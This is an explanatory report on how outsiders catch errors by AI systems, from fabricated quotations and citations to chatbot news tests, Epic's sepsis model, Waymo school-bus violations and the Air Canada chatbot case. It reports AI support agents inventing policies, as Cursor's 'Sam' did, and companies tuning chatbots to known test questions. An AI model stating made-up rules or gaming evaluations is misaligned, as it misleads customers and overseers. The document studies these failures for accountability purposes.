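The clearest example is the technology site CNET, which in late 2022 published 77 short explainers on personal finance that its editors had produced with an AI tool. After somebody pointed out factual errors in one of them, the staff checked all 77 and corrected 41. If outsiders had faulted only that one story, they had found about 2% of the stories that needed correcting. Some of the 41 had only minor faults, such as an incomplete company name, and an audit of articles written entirely by people would also have found some errors.

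This clustering distorts the public record. Catching a writer in one invented quotation prompts a full audit of their work, so the known errors are concentrated among a few writers. Another writer with the same habits who happened not to be caught has no errors on record.

### What this kind of checking misses

A quotation can attract suspicion even when it has no named source who could deny it, as Steven Rosenbaum discovered after publishing *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI, in May 2026. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 faulty quotations survived five rounds of editing. Ben Mullin, a reporter at the *New York Times*, asked him about the source of only one of them, which the book attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The newspaper had the story on its front page two days after they spoke.

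Like the judge in *Mata*, Mullin asked the person relying on the source to produce it, but a reporter can't order an answer as a judge can. News articles also carry few citations, and a journalist's refusal to identify a source proves little because the journalist may have promised that source anonymity.

When a quoted person doesn't exist, there is no one to complain about the quotation. In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper *De Telegraaf* quoted a "Tamara Harema", who said she was chartering flights for travellers stranded in the Middle East. The investigative outlet Bellingcat could find no such flight and concluded that her photograph was probably AI-generated, according to DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026).

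A careless writer is less likely to be caught paraphrasing than quoting, because a paraphrase has no exact words to search for. Tobitt's July 2026 update to the list adds a case in which the *New York Times* attributed a quotation to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was an AI's summary of his views. Without the quotation marks, a critic would have had to argue that the summary was unfair, which is much harder to settle than whether he said the words. Vandermeersch suggested that he should have presented his false quotations as paraphrases, and Bell objected that there had been nothing to paraphrase. She was right, but NRC would have had a much harder time proving that if he had used paraphrases.

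Wrong figures are also easy to overlook, because no particular person recognises a number as their own. CNET corrected some transposed digits that its staff found only because they rechecked every story.

The volume of AI-assisted news makes this problem worse. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a writer who publishes more than 50 stories a day on the business site Quartz. NRC's whole investigation covered 53 posts, about as many as that writer publishes in a day. Local news has a different problem. Only a few dozen people may know what happened at a town meeting, and in a town with one newspaper, a reader with a complaint about it has no rival outlet to go to.

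Outsiders can't check a report they never see. Rudge could read Deloitte's report because the Australian government had put it online. Consultants also write reports for companies that keep them private, and a citation to a nonexistent book in one of those would probably never be corrected. The known cases involve governments at least partly because governments publish, so they don't show that consultants take less care over public work.

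### Where a complaint can go

Someone who recognises an invented quotation or source can report it to several kinds of body, nearly all of which act only after receiving a complaint. In the table below, a readers' editor is an employee who handles complaints separately from the editors who run the news. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) is the UK's largest press regulator, which publishers join voluntarily.

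| Forum | What usually starts an inquiry | What it can require | Checks without a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor, through a corrections page | A complaint, a rival's story or a reporter's admission | A correction or the removal of an article | Seldom, except after a known error |
| Readers' editor | A reader's complaint | Usually a correction or clarification | Seldom |
| Press council or regulator, such as IPSO | A complaint | A published correction or ruling; IPSO can also fine a member for serious, systemic failings | IPSO can open an investigation itself, but does not routinely check articles |
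| Government that paid for a report | A news story or its own review | Revisions, and money back if the contract or the consultant allows it | It could, before accepting the report |

An editor can act within hours, as Ars Technica's did, but also decides how much to admit. Fisher wrote in Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) that the site had reviewed recent work and found no further problems. He did not say how many articles it had reviewed or how, so readers cannot judge how reliable that assurance is. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* said the note also failed to explain how the fabricated quotes came to be published or what would prevent a repeat. *De Telegraaf* dealt with the Harema story by removing the photograph.

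Press councils seem to have played no part in exposing these errors. IPSO accepts complaints about significant inaccuracies even from people the article does not mention, so someone like Rudge could complain to it about a newspaper. But deciding whether a publisher broke a code of practice takes IPSO far longer than an editor needs to delete an invented quotation, and IPSO has no power over publishers that have not joined. The United States, where Ars Technica is based, has no national press council.

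Governments have more leverage because they have a contract and sometimes still hold part of the fee. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its Australian fee, although Senator Barbara Pocock wanted the full AU$440,000 back. Newfoundland and Labrador had already paid its fee in eight instalments. Days after the Independent's story, the province had not announced a refund, and the report was still on its website.

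A government that has commissioned and published a report also has an interest in the report being sound. The Australian department let Deloitte review the references, then said that the substance and recommendations stood. That may be true if the false references were only "tokens of legitimacy", as Rudge called the academic work cited in the report. Deloitte made the same claim about its Canadian report, but it is harder to accept there because the Independent found that some of the cost-effectiveness analysis drew on made-up papers. Rudge could show that a book did not exist, but finding out whether a recommendation depended on it would probably require the consultants' working papers.

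Journalists also do not need to wait for a complaint. *De Groene Amsterdammer*, a Dutch weekly, counted scientific articles with fake references, much as Topaz and colleagues did, and found one in 1,400 in 2023 and one in 200 in 2026, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles*. Someone could do the same for quotations that newspapers take from blogs, speeches and published reports. Interview quotations have to be checked against the reporter's recording or notes, if the reporter kept any, and outsiders normally cannot see them.

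## Testing chatbots from outside by asking them questions

Outsiders can't read most of what a public chatbot tells its users, but they can ask it questions themselves. An outside test does this systematically, using only the access any member of the public has. The testers score every answer, so they can calculate an error rate, which applies only to the questions they asked.

### How to build a test

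Testers can make a test easy or hard through their choice of questions. Some copy what people really ask, while others look for weak spots. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, includes a question with a deliberate mistake. It assumed that people could put £25,000 a year into an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both missed the mistake. Real savers get the limit wrong too, so the question was fair, but a test made entirely of such traps would exaggerate how often chatbots mislead people in everyday use.

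Testers should also decide what the right answer is before they read the responses, because a fluent wrong answer can be persuasive. Official records help with this. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the UK government's website and tested 11 models on them. Contested subjects have no such answer key, so *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study of eight chatbots in 15 countries, relied on experts to score answers for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

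Testers normally ask each question in a new chat, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, and save the full response with its links and the date. They remove the chatbot's name before giving the answer to a rater, who scores it against written criteria.

Raters can interpret the same criteria differently, so a careful tester has two people score some of the same answers and measures how far they agree. Some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

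κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each flag 45% of answers as seriously flawed. If they flagged answers at random, they would still agree on 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 50.5% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ 0.495, or about 0.6. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when errors are rare. Two raters who each flag 5% of answers at random would agree on 90.5%, so 90% agreement would be no evidence that they were applying the same standard.

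### What 22 broadcasters found in 2025

The largest test of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part.

The organisers took 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They preferred questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something, and did not select for difficulty. Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search tool Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI tools from their websites lifted the blocks.

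Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which chatbot had written them. They checked the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the chatbot. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 128 (12%) had a significant problem in the quotations.

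Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Most of Gemini's problems were with sourcing. When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it relied on a satirical Radio France segment and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in the answer.

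Gemini had the worst overall score but did best on general factual accuracy. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14% of its answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. They scored quotations separately, and Gemini did worst on those.

The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) says in its headline that they do so "45% of the time". That figure overstates the result because it includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or too little context. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies.

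The BBC and EBU published no figure for agreement between raters. Instead, each broadcaster's project team checked whether every significant issue had clear evidence behind it, and a central team did a further check. These checks would catch a journalist who was too harsh more easily than one who missed an error. It is quite possible that journalists missed errors, since they reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

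### Two tests from 2026

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, designed its test to catch answers that change. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, staff asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then scored the responses to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

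Full Fact scored chatbot answers on five criteria. Factuality and timeliness cover whether an answer is right and up to date. Transparency covers whether it gives sources and indicates uncertainty. Consistency means that the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. Civic responsibility means that it gives balanced answers to democratically important questions and doesn't spread misinformation.

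Full Fact found that many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. But some gave old figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A Scottish patient who is given the English rule, for example, may get the wrong answer. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies.

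The American public broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, supplied the stories and its own fact-checks. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

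In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met none of these conditions counted as a fail, and one that met some but not all counted as muddled.

The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though NPR marked the search engines leniently, failing a page of results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed.

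### Why the results differ

About 75% of answers passed NPR's test, and 55% of answers in the BBC and EBU study had no significant issue, but the two tests measured different things. NPR judged the central claim of each answer and did not check every sentence or require working links. The closest measure in the BBC and EBU study is accuracy, and 80% of answers had no significant accuracy problem. By that comparison, the chatbots did slightly worse in NPR's 2026 test, although half of NPR's questions contained a false assumption.

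In a third study, the failure rate depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but about 36% contained a factual error.

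| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| BBC and EBU | Any issue, however small | 81% |
| BBC and EBU | At least one significant issue | 45% |
| BBC and EBU | A significant problem with accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Forum AI, election answers | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Forum AI, election answers | At least one factual error | About 36% |
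| NPR and NewsGuard | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |

The choice of questions also strongly affects the error rate. Excluding sourcing problems, the broadcasters' journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. With 30 questions like the World Cup one, they would have reported a much lower error rate for the same chatbots.

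NPR's questions may have been easier than they look, because a false story prominent enough for NewsGuard to investigate has often drawn a published rebuttal that a chatbot with web access can find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools do worse when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

Local elections are a good example of a subject with few reliable sources. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test of six models, points out that the rules can differ from county to county and change between elections. Shortly before the US midterms in November 2026, *The Washington Post* asked chatbots for voter guides and got invented races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026). Those chatbots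 were at least as new as the ones NPR had tested, so their age does not explain the worse result.

Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that most chatbots declined to answer many questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered everything in 2025. Refusing to answer avoids false statements but doesn't help the person asking.

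NPR's 25% error rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 35%, because NPR's six chatbots did not include the two that most often produced false claims in 2025, Inflection (57%) and Perplexity (47%). Leaving them out would have lowered the average even if no chatbot had improved.

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which rated chatbots in two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second, but part of the gain may come from easier questions. The second round required choosing questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly.

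The broadcasters' 45% describes products that people used in mid-2025. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already replaced that model by the time the study came out in October. No later round seems to have appeared. In July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of news, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited only the 2025 figures. The 45% is therefore a poor estimate for today's chatbots, which may perform better or worse.

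### Whether broadcasters can judge chatbots fairly

Broadcasters compete with chatbots for people's attention. In the foreword to their study, the BBC and EBU complain that AI answers may be drawing readers away from publishers, and they ask for more control over how chatbots use their content. They still count as independent verifiers, but they have a reason to grade harshly because they may gain when people reject a chatbot's answers.

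Hiding the chatbots' names made it harder for journalists to favour one chatbot over another, but they still knew that every answer came from a chatbot. It therefore protects the ranking from bias better than it protects the overall error rate. The ranking could still be biased, because journalists who had used the chatbots could often have guessed which was which from their style. The broadcasters noticed that Copilot wrote shorter answers and that ChatGPT and Perplexity used more headings and lists.

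Testers could mix in answers written by people and have the raters score them in the same way. If the journalists found significant issues in, say, 30% of the human answers, the chatbots' 45% would be only 15 points higher. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested adding such a comparison and independent reviewers after the first BBC round. The BBC and EBU acknowledge that news organisations sometimes make the same kinds of error, but they did not measure how often.

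The commercial motive does not seem to decide the results. NPR was one of the 22 broadcasters in the 2025 study, and a year later it published a test and reported in the headline that chatbots "did surprisingly well".

Publishing the reference answers is a stronger protection, because a company that disagrees with a score can point to the answer it disputes. Full Fact has published its questions, benchmark answers and analysis. This works well for a question such as how many people died in an earthquake on a given date, but less well for judging context, because two honest journalists may disagree about how much background a reader needs.

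Companies dispute the scoring. A Google spokesperson told NPR that many of the "failed" responses had given useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and not typical of normal use. The objection about rare questions is fair if someone treats NPR's result as an everyday error rate. The objection about useful context is weaker. Meta's chatbot, for instance, treated a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, so anyone who stopped reading before then would have been told the story was true.

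### When answers change from day to day

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday because the model generates its answers partly at random, its web search returns different pages, or the company has updated the product. A tester who asks only once cannot tell whether the chatbot is always right or happened to be right that time.

Asking a chatbot the same question repeatedly is much more likely to reveal a failure than asking once. Suppose a chatbot gets a question right 99% of the time and each day's answer is independent of the others. Someone who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing it fail, while someone who asks every day for ten weeks has a 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ chance, or about 51%, of seeing it fail at least once.

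AI developers have also started to measure reliability. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam repeats easy questions to test whether a model gets them right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, from one of Google's rivals, scored 92.4%.

Repeating a question does not make up for asking too few different ones. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks would give 1,540 responses from each chatbot but still cover only 22 subjects. NPR had 30 questions and apparently asked each chatbot every question once. For a chatbot that debunks 75% of the stories, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is roughly 15 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the 30 questions cover only 15 stories. Small differences in score between the six chatbots therefore mean very little.

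### Tuning to known questions

Once a company knows the test questions, it can correct its chatbot's answers to them without making the chatbot more reliable in general. NPR's test has already led to some such changes. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes flagged answers "continuously".

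These are the clearest signs that an outside test led a company to change its product. People who ask those questions on Bing now see ordinary links, which in NPR's test were more likely than AI summaries to challenge a falsehood. But NPR did not report whether Bing had also improved on similar questions that NPR had not sent to Microsoft.

Scores can also rise without any action by the company, because a chatbot with web access can read the tester's published answers. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months when it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims. Some of the chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. This is good for users, but repeating such a question partly tests whether the chatbot can find those articles. Some chatbots kept giving wrong answers after the articles appeared.

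Testers can tell real improvement from tuning to the published questions by keeping some questions secret. Suppose a tester publishes 100 questions, keeps 100 similar ones secret, and finds that a chatbot gets 70% right on both sets. A year later it gets 95% of the published questions right and 74% of the secret ones. Only about four of the 25 points carried over to the secret questions, and with 100 questions even that gain could easily be chance.

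When testers keep their questions secret, outsiders can't check the scoring. Testers can instead publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next round, though the new set may be harder or easier than the old. The company that runs the chatbot also receives every question when the tester asks it, so secrecy is never complete. Testers who use ordinary accounts are hard to pick out among millions of users, but sending the same 22 questions every day makes them easier to spot.

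In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity Full Fact commits to publishing its results in full and plans further reports over the next year. If it reuses the same questions, a rising score will be hard to interpret.

### What outside tests cannot see

Testers write their own questions, so they don't learn what people actually ask or how a conversation develops. In the broadcasters' test, testers asked each question in a new chat and the chatbot had one chance to answer. Real users ask follow-up questions, which can improve the answers. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better response. Users can also make the answers worse, for example by insisting on a mistaken belief until the chatbot agrees.

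The choice of product and language limits the results too. The broadcasters tested only free versions, and NPR asked its questions only in English. NPR mentions research showing that models describe China's government and leaders more favourably when people ask in Chinese.

A wrong answer also does no harm if the user doesn't believe it, and a test that only scores answers can't show whether users believe them. For the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, researchers asked whether people in the UK used AI to learn about politics and tested how doing so affected what they knew. This can show whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed, but it is less useful for finding the specific errors a company needs to fix.

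Outsiders can't question many AI systems, such as a bank's internal assistant or software that writes up a doctor's notes, because these have no public chat window. Finding their errors usually takes an audit with privileged access or someone who has a separate record of what happened. Testers can question an airline's support chatbot by posing as customers, but a chatbot that answers a simple refund question correctly may still mislead a passenger whose booking involves two airlines and a missed connection.

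## Who holds the record: hospitals, school buses and customer service chats

Outsiders can't test a hospital's warning system or a driverless taxi by asking it questions, as they can with a public chatbot. To find its errors, they need a record of what it did and a record of what was true. A hospital has both for its own patients, and some school districts have both for the cars that pass their buses, but an airline's customer usually has neither.

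### A hospital compares alerts with its own patients

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that can damage the organs, and fast treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When University of Michigan researchers set out to examine the model, they noted that nobody had published an independent validation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

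The university's hospital was already running the model, which scored each patient every 15 minutes, and it also had the patients' charts. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) used medical records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 to determine which patients had developed sepsis. They applied official surveillance criteria, together with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They then compared the model's scores with these outcomes, leaving out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, because a warning is of little use by then.

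The Michigan researchers mainly used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so about 12% of the alerts were right. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information, since only 183 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment they might have sped up.

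Epic's figures were higher largely because it defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, thought Epic's definition was less useful to hospitals and patients, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic criticised the Michigan findings.

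The hospital used the model, so it was not strictly an outsider, but it had not built the model and had its own record of what happened to the patients. Without that record, the researchers would have had to accept both Epic's definition and Epic's data.

Checking also took fairly little work. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. The model had already produced its scores in normal use, so the researchers "only had to pull the data" and analyse it. Other hospitals with the model had the same kinds of data, yet three years passed between the model's release and the Michigan results. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without validating them, and the free-rider problem may be one reason, though Michigan's researchers did get a publication from their work.

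One hospital's result may not hold elsewhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside validations of Epic's first model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

### What changed at Epic

Epic released a new sepsis model in August 2022 and switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. Both changes addressed criticisms in the Michigan study, but the study may not have prompted them. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the study came out.

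Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The old version kept running silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients.

| Model | Epic's reported AUC | AUC measured by hospital researchers |
|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
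| First version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | Not reported for these patients | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second version, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.83–0.86, from three other tests | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the researchers' results roughly matched Epic's figures. The new version beat the old one at all four health systems, but it still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

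Even a hospital's own record has gaps. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognised a case, the study did not count the model's failure to flag it as a miss. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the tests that later make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new model arrived, which suggests the second was small.

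### Cameras on Austin's school buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras to catch drivers who don't, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The camera company, BusPatrol, filters the footage and sends likely violations to the district's police, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If the police agree, a citation is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner.

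The district had therefore been recording the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, without intending to. Nobody there noticed a pattern until after an Atlanta television station aired video in September 2025 of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October, citing a media report. The Atlanta incident led Austin's district to review its own footage. The bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, an assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

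By late November the district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week.

Waymo had meanwhile found the fault itself, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly classified them as being in its way, and they drove on. The company's monitoring picked up the first known case, on 22 September, which had not led to a citation. Its engineers identified the cause in October and rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November.

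The district's footage was most useful after that, because it let outsiders check the fix. Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. Austin ISD wrote back that five of the 19 violations had happened since then, including one in which a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, since the rollout took 12 days.

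On 24 November, Tanya Topka (2025), who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo, citing the district's count and asking whether the company planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The timing suggests that the question had some effect, but Waymo did not give it as a reason. In the recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and did not explain why its number was lower than the district's 19.

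The recall did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an Austin school bus that was picking up students, then passed it while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal body that investigates transport accidents, traces the violation to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No" to the car's query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A camera on the bus could show the car driving past, but not that exchange. Outsiders can often prove an error with their own records but still need the company's records to explain it.

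In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Without school-bus cameras, the regulator would have had to rely much more on Waymo for evidence that the fix worked. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging for cities whose buses have cameras, but elsewhere a car could pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation.

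The footage doesn't show whether Waymo cars are worse than human drivers. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary passenger cars. The district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August by the time it had found 19 Waymo violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Comparing the two requires knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. The district's system picks out vehicles that fail to stop, so it doesn't count the Waymo cars that waited properly.

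### A refund, a screenshot and a tribunal

In customer service, the company that runs the chatbot can log every conversation, and it also writes the policies that the answers should match. The customer sees only one conversation and seldom has a reason to save it. If an answer is wrong, the customer's loss is usually too small to justify a dispute.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers quotes the website's chatbot as telling customers who "have already travelled" that they could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

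The airline's policy did not allow bereavement requests after the trip. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with this policy, so the customer had access to a reference record. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Rivers found no evidence that the employee had said whether a customer could apply after the trip.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full fare and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Emails with the airline continued into the following year, and on 5 February Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat. An employee replied three days later that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct policy, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to the tribunal, which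 handles small disputes in British Columbia.

Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. When the airline also argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part more than another and should not have to check one against the other. By that reasoning, the company has to make sure its chatbot is right, even when the customer could easily have looked up the answer.

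The airline gave the tribunal little from its own records. It provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. It relied on its tariff, the contract that sets out its fares and conditions, but did not supply the relevant part. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

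A tribunal can use the same principle against a company that withholds a chat log. But the customer first has to bring a case, with enough evidence to be believed. Rivers mentions only one record of the chat, Moffatt's screenshot.

On 14 February 2024, fifteen months after the chat, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

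The damages appear to be $20 too low because of two $10 arithmetic errors. Rivers gives the prices of the two tickets as $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but he used a total of $1,630.36. He also calculated that the flight to Toronto would have cost $474.23 at the bereavement rate, but the fare, charges and tax he lists for it add up to $464.23. Anyone can check these sums because the tribunal published its figures, but people outside Air Canada can't find out how many other customers got the same answer from the chatbot, or how many of them paid full fare because of it.

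### Customers who compared notes

Users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, exposed an invented policy much faster. In April 2025, some of them found that switching between devices logged them out. When one wrote to customer support, an AI system called "Sam" replied by email, citing a nonexistent policy of "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

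A user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The story spread quickly, and some people said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then admitted on Reddit that a support bot had given an "incorrect response". He said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*).

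Cursor's customers were in an unusually good position to expose the error because the supposed rule affected anyone who worked on more than one machine, and many of those people read the same forums. Airline passengers rarely share a forum, and a wrong answer about one person's booking may not matter to anyone else.

Even together, Cursor's users couldn't prove that the policy was invented. A company can change its login rules at any time, so a false announcement of a new rule looks much like a true one. But the users could complain enough that somebody who knew the real policy had to respond. The public record is also fragile, since the original Reddit post was gone by the time eWeek described it.

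Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, told Goldman that she had received the same canned reply several times, probably from an AI, while her problem went unsolved. If none of those replies stated anything false, there would be nothing to check against a policy, and only the whole conversation would show that the support had failed.

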